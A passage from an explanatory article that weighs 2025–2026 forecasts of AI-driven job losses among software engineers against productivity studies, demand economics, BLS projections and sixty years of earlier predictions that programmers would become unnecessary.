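# Predicted AI job losses in software engineering and the record of earlier automation forecasts

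## What has been predicted for software engineers, and how to score a jobs forecast

Software engineers design, write, test and maintain computer programs. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, executives, investors and journalists have increasingly predicted that AI will soon do most of this work and that employers will then need far fewer engineers. Programmers heard the same prediction decades earlier, as did radiologists, bank tellers and drafters. Enough time has passed to judge those older forecasts, so they offer a check on the new ones and on the suspicion that forecasters overestimate near-term losses, meaning losses within about five years of the forecast.

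In this debate, "engineers" nearly always means software engineers. The rest of engineering comes up mainly because of drafters, who turn other people's designs into technical drawings. Their move from drawing boards to computers is the closest older case.

### Predictions from 2025 and 2026

The most quoted forecasts come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what an application should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the result was secure. He thought human productivity would rise as long as some of these tasks were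 left to people. He expected AI to take over "all those little islands" eventually, but gave no date for that and no figure for jobs. Fortune (2025) nonetheless introduced the remark as a prediction that "could kill thousands of jobs".

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May 2025, Amodei said that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The sectors listed included technology, finance, law and consulting. He has since kept the number but changed his tone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that by May 2026 Amodei was saying that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people spread out over the remaining 10 percent and get ten times as much done. A month later he was saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

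At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei guessed that models might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do, from start to finish. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the stage with him, expected that for roughly the next five years some jobs would be disrupted and better ones created, as usual. He thought AI might begin to affect junior jobs and internships during 2026.

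Matt Shumer, co-founder of the AI company OthersideAI, then brought the argument to people outside the industry with his essay "Something Big Is Happening", posted on 9 February 2026. In the shorter version that Fortune ran two days later, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) wrote that he was "no longer needed for the actual technical work" of his own job, and that lawyers, accountants, analysts and others would have the same experience next. He wrote that the capability for "massive disruption" could arrive by the end of 2026, and that the following two to five years would be "disorienting". He also repeated the forecast Amodei had given Axios, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but changed "could" to "will".

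The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its newest ten-year projections on 27 August 2026. Its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects that the number of software developers will grow 10 percent, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035. The BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) gives 3.5 percent for all occupations. The previous edition, which the BLS (2026) was still quoting in July, projected 15.8 percent growth in developers between 2024 and 2034. That works out at about 1.96 million developers in 2034, some 70,000 more than the new edition projects for 2035.

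Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, also disagrees with his chief executive about the near term. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he did not think AI would make unemployment "noticeably higher" within a year.

### What AI can do, and what employers then do

Most of these predictions claim that AI will be able to do certain work by a certain date, and that employers will then keep or hire fewer people. Evidence for the first claim comes from testing the tools and watching them at work. The second claim also depends on how fast firms adopt the tools, what work remains for people, and how much more software customers want when it gets cheaper.

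Amodei separates his forecast for AI capability from his forecast for job losses. Pressed at Davos, he said that AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, "maybe a little longer", but that he still expected the job losses within one to five years. He admitted that the dates do not seem to line up, and attributed the gap to a lag and to the labour market's ability to adapt, which he fears AI will eventually overwhelm. According to Fortune's (2026) account of the long essay he published that month, he likewise forecast that AI would displace "only" half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years because human-level AI will take time to spread.

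Headlines usually leave out the lag between a new AI capability and its effect on jobs. Small (2026) opened a report on the Davos session, *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, by saying that software engineers "may soon be an extinct species", which Amodei had not said. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could work as a sort of mid-level engineer, and that this would eventually reduce the need for people to do the work. Axios applied his date for the capability to the jobs, reporting that mid-level coders would be unnecessary soon, "perhaps in this calendar year".

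Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and Lauren Wong argue in *Will AI replace coders* (2026) that one of the main errors in this kind of forecast is to infer what will happen to work from what a model can do. They draw a comparison with virtual reality headsets, which technology leaders promised would change office work. The headsets improved, but most firms still found no problem that they solved well enough to justify the cost and trouble of fitting them in. The comparison is weak for coding tools, which software firms have adopted very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, make an argument that holds even when adoption is fast. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that works for its users. AI compresses the second part, but they argue that better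 models alone will not automate the other two. That claim is open to dispute, since those two parts are much the same tasks as Amodei's "little islands", which he expects AI to take over as well.

Sceptics can confuse the two claims just as easily. In Policy Circle's *Alarmist AI job loss predictions need a reality check*, Alok Aggarwal, who heads a data analytics company, forecast that large-scale displacement would not come before the 2030s. He argued partly that firms are slow to change how they work, which may well be true. He also relied on AI accuracy having levelled off at about 92 percent, and on an experiment in which the best AI agent finished only 24 percent of the tasks in a simulated software company. Models have long since passed both figures. His date could still turn out right if firms adapt slowly, even though he underestimated how much AI would improve.

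A coding agent is an AI system that takes a description in plain English, writes the program, runs it, and finds and fixes faults without a person directing each step. In late 2026, such agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of task they can complete had been doubling about every six months. Vredenburgh and Wong cite this result but warn against inferring job losses from it. As early as January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some prominent engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer wrote code by hand. Because the tools are this capable, anyone who doubts the employment forecasts has to explain why firms would still employ engineers.

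### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

To score a jobs forecast, a reader needs to know which occupation it covers, by what date, on what measure, and compared with what.

Whether a jobs forecast proves right can depend on the measure used. The *employment level* is the number of people in an occupation. The *relative gap* is how far one group has fallen behind another, such as developers under 25 behind older developers, and it can widen while total employment grows. *Layoffs* count people whom firms dismiss, so they exclude graduates who were never hired. *Unemployment* counts people who are looking for work and have none, so it excludes former engineers who now sell insurance. Half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching 10 percent if the people affected found other work, so Amodei's May 2025 forecast contains two predictions, and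 one may come true without the other. The prediction about entry-level jobs is also hard to check because US occupational statistics have no category for them, and researchers have to use a stand-in, usually the worker's age.

*Displacement* means a fall in employment that a technology causes, through layoffs or through hiring that does not happen, compared with what employment would have been without it. That comparison is the part forecasters most often leave out. Suppose an occupation of 1.7 million would have grown to 2 million without AI and grows to 1.9 million with it. AI has then displaced 100,000 workers, even though the occupation added 200,000. Leaving out the comparison can also make displacement look larger than it is. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, who chaired the Davos session, pointed out that the studies she had seen attributed the recent rise in US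 unemployment to firms having hired too many people after the pandemic. A forecaster who simply counted those job losses would wrongly attribute them to AI.

*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, and newspapers regularly mistake it for displacement. Some researchers count a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, could cut the time it takes by at least half. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began sorting occupations into four exposure groups, from low to very high. It combined three measures of what AI could in theory do with two measures of what people actually use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that a category is neither an employment forecast nor an estimate of how many workers AI will replace. The categories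 rank occupations against each other, so "very high" means high compared with other jobs. The theoretical measures reflect what AI could do no later than mid-2023. All five measures treat an occupation's tasks as separate, so they don't account for a task that holds up all the others.

Shumer's essay makes a forecast that can't be scored. He writes that over the medium term no computer work is safe, and that AI will take over "significant parts" of any job done on a screen, but he doesn't specify an occupation, a year or a measure. He could claim to be right in 2030 if there were more developers than ever and they spent their days supervising agents, or if half of them were out of work. A testable version might be that by 2030 the BLS will count at least 20 percent fewer software developers than in 2025 (about 1.37 million or fewer), while employment in occupations with low exposure holds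 steady. Shumer has not said this and might not accept it.

The BLS projection can be proved wrong, because it gives a level for an officially defined occupation that anyone will be able to check in 2035. If growth were even, which the agency does not promise, there would be about 1.8 million developers in 2030. The projection does not include a view on AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* technical note, the agency assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past, and that the economy will be at full employment in the final year. The method therefore cannot produce mass unemployment, whatever AI does. If productivity grew faster by the same amount in every industry, projected output would rise and projected employment would stay the same. The agency adds that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology moves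 much faster than before, and that the projections are "not intended to be a forecast". Amodei's case rests on technology moving much faster than before, so the BLS figure does not contradict him. It is more useful as the missing baseline, a rough picture of developer employment if AI behaves like earlier technology. Even then, a recession could open a gap between the baseline and actual employment that had nothing to do with AI.

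The table sets out when each prediction falls due.

| Prediction | What it is about | Measure | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | Capability and use | AI writes 90% of code; whose code, he did not say | June to September 2025 |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Employment | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs; unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Capability | AI does most or all of software engineers' work | July 2026 to January 2027 |
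| Shumer, February 2026 | Capability, with jobs implied | None | End of 2026 for capability |
| McCrory, July 2026 | Employment | No noticeable AI-driven rise in US unemployment | July 2027 |
| BLS, August 2026 | Employment | 1,892,600 software developers | 2035 |

Even the 90 percent figure, which looks precise, can be scored in different ways. Fortune judged it largely true of Anthropic itself, but a forecast about one company is much easier to meet than one about all the world's code.

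### Programmers and developers

US statistics divide the people who make software into separate occupations. A *computer programmer* writes and tests code to somebody else's design. A *software developer* works out what users need and designs the software, often writing code as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) treats software engineers as a kind of developer, and developers outnumber programmers by more than ten to one. The BLS's *Computer Programmers* lists 139,400 programmers in 2023 and projects a fall of 10 percent by 2033. A journalist can find official support for predicting either growth or decline, depending on which occupation they cite.

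The split between programmers and developers happens to match the distinction Amodei drew in March 2025. He expected AI to take over writing code, which is the programmer's job, within a year. He expected people to keep specifying the application and making design decisions for the time being, and the BLS lists those tasks among the developer's duties. If he was right about the order, programmer employment should fall first and developer employment should hold up for longer.

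A fall in the number of programmers would not prove that AI had displaced anyone. The BLS lists automation, including AI, among its reasons for the projected decline, but it also says that developers increasingly do the more skilled programming tasks. That shift moves jobs from programmers to developers, the larger occupation, so a fair score has to count the two together.

### Where a forecaster starts

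Once a forecaster has a well-formed question, the usual first estimate is a *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurred in comparable past cases. In a hypothetical example, experts predicted that machines would soon eliminate twenty occupations, and three of those occupations lost a quarter of their jobs within five years. The base rate for such a loss would be 15 percent. The forecaster then adjusts that figure up or down for whatever is different about the present case.

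The cases counted to get a base rate are called the *reference class*, and most of the disagreement is over which cases to include. One could include every occupation that somebody once declared doomed, or only those in which a machine took over the central task. The narrower class will probably give a higher rate of loss, and software engineering in 2026 arguably belongs to it. Shumer would reject both classes. He argues that AI differs from every earlier wave of automation because it improves at all mental work at once and leaves displaced workers no "convenient gap to move into". If he is right, a base rate drawn from looms, cash machines and drafting software will be too low, and the forecaster has to estimate by how much and give evidence for the estimate.

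## Why faster engineers need not mean fewer engineers

Faster engineers make software cheaper, and customers buy more of it when the price falls. The number of engineers grows if total software output grows faster than output per engineer, and shrinks if it grows more slowly. Many people who forecast job losses assume, usually without saying so, that the world needs a fixed amount of software, in which case employers would need half as many engineers once each one worked twice as fast.

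### How cheaper software can add jobs

Economists describe how buyers respond to price with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Call it e. Let A be the multiple by which output per engineer rises, so that A = 1.5 means each engineer produces half as much again. To keep the first version simple, suppose that engineers' pay is the only cost of software, that their pay does not change, and that competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers. Then:

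1. A unit of software takes 1/A as much labour, so its price falls to 1/A of what it was.
2. Customers buy A^e times as much.
3. Each engineer produces A times as much, so the number of engineers changes by a factor of A^e divided by A, which is A^(e−1).

If engineers become 1.5 times as productive (A = 1.5) and the price of software falls by a third as a result, the effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. If e = 1.5, customers buy 84 percent more software and employment rises by about 22 percent. If e = 1, employment doesn't change. If e = 0.5, customers buy only 22 percent more software and employment falls by about 18 percent.

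This version is too optimistic, because engineers are only part of what software costs. Firms also pay for servers, sales staff, managers and the AI itself. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers make up 60 percent of costs. When they become 1.5 times as productive, that 60 falls to 40 while the other 40 stays the same, so the cost of a unit falls only to 0.8 of its old level. At e = 1.5, customers buy 40 percent more. Each engineer produces 50 percent more, so employment falls by about 7 percent. For employment to stay the same, e has to be about 1.8.

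| Price elasticity (e) | Change in employment if engineers are the whole cost | Change if engineers are 60% of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −18% | −25% |
| 1.0 | 0% | −17% |
| 1.5 | +22% | −7% |
| 2.0 | +50% | +4% |

The break-even point also rises with A. Amodei has talked of people getting ten times as much done. With A = 10 and engineers at 60 percent of costs, a unit of software would still cost 46 percent of what it did, because other costs wouldn't change. Employment would hold steady only if e were about 3, and at e = 1.5 about two thirds of the jobs would go. Cheaper software can therefore protect jobs when productivity rises moderately but fail to when it rises enormously. Employment also falls if firms keep enough of the saving as profit. In the simple version with A = 1.5 and e = 1.5, firms that kept half of it would end up with 12 percent fewer engineers instead of 22 percent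 more.

The formula leaves out everything else that makes people buy software, such as rising incomes or the arrival of smartphones. It also ignores timing. Customers may take years to respond to a lower price, while a firm can freeze hiring in a week.

### Software since 2003, and cloth before it

Narayanan and Kapoor call software highly "price elastic" but give no number. The most useful evidence comes from *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), in which James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, divided US software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of developers. Output per developer grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022, and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, after ChatGPT appeared.

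Software output grew faster still, at about 9.3 percent a year. Bessen does not give the years for that figure, but it is probably the average for his whole series, which runs from 2003 to 2025. At that rate, output rose about sevenfold over the 22 years. Output per developer rose 150 percent, to two and a half times its starting level, which implies that the number of developers nearly tripled.

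If cheaper production had caused all that growth in demand, and prices had fallen in step with output per developer, e would be about 2.1, well above break-even in the table. That gives cheaper production too much credit, because customers had bought smartphones and moved their business online, and would have wanted far more software in 2025 than in 2003 even at the old prices. Bessen's data can't separate the two causes, but they do show that productivity in this occupation rose a great deal for two decades while employment also rose. A forecaster therefore needs more than evidence that AI makes engineers more productive to conclude that there will be fewer engineers.

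Bessen concludes that a "mere 50 percent improvement" in productivity should add jobs, as earlier improvements did, but his own figures suggest a reason for doubt. At 3.9 percent a year, productivity takes more than ten years to rise 50 percent. If AI delivered the same gain in two years, output would have to grow by more than 22 percent a year to keep employment level, over twice the average output growth he reports. The acceleration since 2022 is far smaller than that so far, and Bessen calls it only suggestive because it covers three years.

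He also describes how the process can end. During the 19th century, machines removed most of the labour from making cloth. The price fell dramatically, people bought much more cloth, and textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, in his phrase, "closets were full". People already used cloth for many things besides clothing, and lower prices attracted few new buyers. From then on, each improvement in the machines reduced employment. Steel and cars followed a similar path.

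Bessen thinks software employment could fall as it did in textiles if customers stopped wanting new or better software, or if firms could produce it with no human labour. He expects neither soon. The textile case is reassuring about timing, since demand took generations to be satisfied. But a forecaster looking only at employment during the decades of growth would have seen no sign of the later decline.

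### How much faster engineers have become

Early trials found large speedups on small tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues paid programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types, finished in 55.8 percent less time than those without it. But exercises like this appear many times in a model's training data, and few engineers spend their week writing a web server from scratch. A later trial with 96 Google engineers found them about 21 percent faster with AI, according to the summary in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), though the result became statistically weaker once the researchers controlled for other factors.

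Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer then tested Copilot on their developers' ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pools the results for 4,867 developers. Each company gave a randomly chosen group access before the rest, between 2022 and 2023. Developers using Copilot completed about 26 percent more tasks a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent. The least experienced developers gained the most. The trials had practical problems typical of real firms. Only 8.5 percent of the Microsoft developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and Microsoft ended its test early because the comparison group wanted the tool too.

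By contrast, a 2025 METR trial found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from early 2025, which are far weaker than today's. The projects were also old and had strict quality standards, which made them difficult for a tool that doesn't know the code. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

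The trial's more lasting lesson is that surveys in which engineers estimate their own speed-up are weak evidence, and a chief executive's estimate of that speed-up is probably weaker. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they believed it had saved them 20 percent, though it had slowed them down. The researchers also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result. The economists expected savings of 39 percent, and the machine-learning experts expected 38 percent.

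METR began a larger version of the trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI (range 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less (range 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both ranges include zero. METR thinks the true saving is larger, because the developers who like AI best had become unwilling to work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would have taken him twenty.

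*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the same data, estimates the saving at 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. No reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted. The experiment broke down because the tools had become popular, which is some evidence that they had become useful.

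The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source programmers store their work, and compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the year before. *Commits*, the small bundles of changes that developers save as they work, rose 40 percent with autocomplete tools, 140 percent once developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180 percent once they added agents that work alone. The gains were smaller at later stages. The number of projects that developers worked on rose 50 percent, and the number of *releases*, finished versions that people can install, rose 30 percent. Developers chose when to adopt, so this was not a randomised trial, but the researchers matched them on earlier activity and found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead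 before they adopted the tools.

Demirer and his co-authors attribute the shrinkage to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows it. This elasticity, which is different from e, measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. A simplified example has a single stage in which code and human effort carry equal weight. At that elasticity, doubling the code while human effort stays fixed raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent.

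The A in the jobs formula is finished software per engineer, so 1.3 is a better guess for these developers than the 2.8 their commits would suggest. At A = 1.3, with engineers at 60 percent of costs, employment would fall 4 percent if e were 1.5 and 17 percent if e were 0.5. A 17 percent fall would be a serious loss, but much smaller than the headline forecasts. The guess could be low, because a count of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains, and because the agents have kept improving since the study's data ended.

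### Whether AI came to write 90 percent of the code

Executives tend to quote a different number, the share of code that AI writes. Amodei forecast that this share would reach 90 percent between June and September 2025. In October he said this was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

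His company's later figures vary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80 percent in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to The Decoder, the estimate of more than 90 percent is higher because it includes scripts and experimental code, much of which never goes into a product. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline figure of 90 percent from the papers Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that its models wrote or co-wrote a similar share of OpenAI's code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

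Elsewhere the share was lower. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, put it at 65 percent of new code in April 2026. In February 2026 METR cited an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4 percent of commits on GitHub. AI's total share there was certainly higher, because developers also used other tools and some pasted in AI-written code under their own names, but 90 percent seems very unlikely. Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic roughly on time by the loose measure and up to a year late by the strict one. For the world's code, it was wrong on the dates he gave. He was right about the direction, and closer to the truth about Anthropic than the people who laughed at his forecast in 2025.

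Even at Anthropic, the share of code written by Claude was a poor guide to how many engineers the company needed. In the same October 2025 conversation, Amodei said that when Claude writes 90 percent of the code, a company usually needs just as many engineers, who move to reviewing, supervising and working on the hardest problems. He has an interest in telling customers this, and a company growing as fast as Anthropic would probably be hiring engineers anyway.

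More generally, the share of code AI writes does not translate into jobs lost because coding is only part of an engineer's work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that reviewed earlier studies and found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. If AI made coding instant and left everything else unchanged, an engineer at the low end would get through 1.1 times as much work and one at the high end about 2.6 times as much, though a tool could write 100 percent of the code in both cases.

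Time saved on a task can also overstate the labour it replaces. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But the work had been put off because it wasn't worth an engineer's time, so nobody lost a job to the four years "saved". The firm did more work when the work became cheaper, as customers do in the formula when the price falls.

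Anthropic's measures of its own speed-up, like the GitHub figures, are smaller the more closely they track results. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output, which the company thinks is also somewhat high. In August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. These figures cover different people and different kinds of work, so they can't be treated as a single series. Still, a journalist who used the first figure would get a value of A more than four times as large as one who used the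 last.

### Deciding, building and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into "decide, execute, deliver" and expect people to keep the first and last parts. They argue that AI has already cut most of the time execution takes, so making it instant and perfect would change little. Their main evidence that deciding and delivering slow down releases is the GitHub study, where lines of code rose eightfold but releases rose 30 percent.

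Narayanan and Kapoor give separate reasons why people will still be needed to decide what to build and to deliver it. Deciding what to build means weighing users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes the law. They accept that AI will make more and more of these decisions, but argue that once any competitor can hand a decision to AI, it stops being an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions that AI can't yet make. Delivery involves accountability, because somebody has to answer for software that runs a payroll or a hospital ward. They say societies can keep requiring this through law and professional norms even if AI becomes reliable enough to make it unnecessary. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine instead of lifting loads by hand.

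Supervision does take time. In one dataset they cite, from developers who agreed to have their sessions recorded, only 44 percent of the code agents produced ended up in the work the developers saved. Narayanan has since gone further. In July, Fortune (2026) described a slide of his that showed the work as two hamburgers, before and after AI. In the second, the meat (coding) has shrunk to a sliver and the buns (deciding and delivering) have swollen. If each piece of software really needs more deciding and delivering than before, the saving per engineer is smaller than the time AI saves on coding.

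The argument is weakest where agents have started to make decisions and check work as well as write code. At Anthropic, Claude now reviews proposed changes before they go into the codebase. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. On the most open-ended engineering problems, where nobody has specified what the answer should look like, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model made the better choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

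Those numbers need discounting because Anthropic sells Claude, another copy of Claude judged both the success rates and the choices of next step, and the human had already gone wrong in all 129 moments. Anthropic itself reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals. But a year earlier almost nobody was measuring whether a model could pick the next step better than a researcher, and the trend on each measure is upward. Anyone who expects the two ends of the sandwich to protect jobs needs to explain why that trend will stop.

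Narayanan and Kapoor's answer on accountability is the stronger of their two because it doesn't depend on AI remaining bad at anything. A hospital can require a human signature however good the software gets. But the argument doesn't establish how many engineers will be needed. One engineer might sign for the work of three agents or three hundred, and either could satisfy the law. Cranes still have operators, but a building site with a crane needs far fewer people to carry bricks. Whether software employs as many engineers as today therefore depends on how much more of it customers want.

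### Whether demand has a ceiling

Two well-known scholars argued about this in 1966. Robert Heilbroner was an economist who had warned the year before that machines were taking over the "sorting, filing, checking, calculating" skills of the office worker, and that human labour itself was gradually becoming redundant, as Daniel Akst recounts in The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013). Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had just published *The Shape of Automation*, a much calmer book. (It is the same Simon whose predictions about programmers have aged badly.)

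Heilbroner reviewed the book in the *New York Review of Books* in March 1966. Simon expected the average American family to earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, soon after the turn of the century, and was sure families would find uses for the money. In a passage that Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) reproduces from Akst, Heilbroner calculated that 3 percent annual growth would raise the average to $56,000 by 2025, $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 after a century. He thought people would stop wanting more well before then, "unless the economy is to become a collective vomitorium".

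In a letter that The New York Review of Books printed that May, Simon answered that he had great respect for people's ability to "think up reasonable ways of spending $112,000, or twice that, without vomiting". He also pointed out that unemployment was below 4 percent and falling after half a century of rapid technical progress, so technology had evidently not driven people out of work overall. He added that he and Heilbroner meant different things by the long run, since Heilbroner was worrying about 2046 while Simon cared about his own generation and his children's.

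Simon was right about the economy as a whole. Akst notes that he got the income figures wrong but was right that people would have no trouble spending the money. But Simon conceded in his letter that machines had displaced workers from agriculture and manufacturing, and denied only that they had displaced them from the labour market. Total demand can keep rising indefinitely while demand for one product levels off, as it did for cloth. The same happened with food, in the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor draw: people can eat only so many calories, so farm machinery left far fewer people working on farms. If a software engineer loses her job and becomes a nurse, that fits Simon's argument, but her old job still counts as lost in any forecast about software engineers.

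Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is far from its limit. Almost all office work can use more of it, a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code, and people already use AI to write small one-off programs that nobody would have paid an engineer to write. The GitHub study is less encouraging about one part of the market. Demirer and his co-authors also counted new applications in four big online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, though by varying amounts and hardly at all in one store. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any store, and a growing share attracted almost no users.

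Phone apps compete for people's time, which AI does not increase, so demand for them may already be saturated. The researchers could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet. Their study does not cover software that firms buy or build for their own use, where Narayanan and Kapoor see the most room for growth and say most engineers already work. A forecast that demand will save engineering jobs depends mainly on that part of the market.

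## Sixty years of predictions that programmers would no longer be needed

Tools were taking over programmers' work decades before Copilot, and with almost every new one somebody predicted that programmers would no longer be needed. These forecasts are the closest precedents for those of 2025 and 2026 because they concern the same occupation. But some of the famous quotations have lost words or dates in retelling, and people often repeat a salesman's promise as if it were a researcher's prediction.

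### Coders, COBOL and "automatic programming"

The coder's job was the first to disappear. In the late 1940s the mathematicians Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann divided programming between a planner, normally a male scientist, who worked out the method, and a coder, normally a woman, who turned it into machine instructions. According to the historian Nathan Ensmenger's *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (2003), this division broke down on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. The coders had to revisit the mathematics to finish their part, and some scientists ended up leaving them the whole job. During the 1950s most companies dropped the distinction and called everybody a programmer, though the coding work remained.

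A program then was a long list of elementary machine instructions. FORTRAN, for scientific work, and COBOL, for business, let people write something closer to algebra or English, which a program called a compiler translated into those instructions. The industry called this "automatic programming", and Ensmenger writes that the original intention was to eliminate the need for skilled programmers. The committee that designed COBOL in 1959 and 1960 had a milder aim. It agreed "that more people should be able to program" and wanted a language that suited beginners, according to a computer science teacher's blog post, *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026).

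Vendors made bolder claims, and they did not need to give a date because their products were already on sale. According to Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process*, General Electric claimed that its G-WIZ compiler would let managers write their own programs and so do away with programmers. IBM advertised its PL/1 language with "Susie Meyers", a young woman in a miniskirt who had never programmed before but could now write programs.

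Compilers did raise output. The consultant Roger Clarke reports a common view that programmers wrote about as many lines a day in the new languages as in the old, but each line did more. Managers did not start writing COBOL, because writing instructions was only part of the job. Willis Ware, an industry analyst, estimated in 1965 that at least half the hours in a project went on analysing and defining the problem, which no language would shorten. On that estimate, a compiler that made coding instantaneous could at most have doubled a programmer's output. Programmers took on more of the analysis and design, and their status rose. The computer scientist David Parnas later called automatic programming "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language", which *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise* (Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2023) quotes with approval.

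Some people expected faster hardware to have the same effect. In *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, Edsger Dijkstra recalled the "naive expectation" that programming would stop being a problem once computers were powerful enough. Instead, cheaper and faster machines led firms to attempt larger programs, which needed more people.

### Fear of redundancy during a shortage

In the 1950s the press worried mainly about office workers. *Collier's* magazine asked "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?", and *Fortune* wrote of "office robots" that would remove people from the office. IBM lent machines and operators to the 1957 film comedy *Desk Set*, in which an efficiency expert brings a computer into a broadcaster's reference library and the librarians keep their jobs. Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, describes the film as part of IBM's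 campaign to reassure the public. He adds that computers did not displace workers on a large scale outside a few occupations.

Meanwhile, employers could not find enough programmers. The number of computers installed in the United States rose from about 5,400 in 1960 to more than 74,000 in 1970. The System Development Corporation, which wrote the software for an American air defence system, trained 7,000 programmers and analysts between 1956 and 1961. In 1967, one widely quoted study estimated that there were 100,000 programmers and an immediate need for at least 50,000 more. Service bureaus in New York gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them permanent jobs on release.

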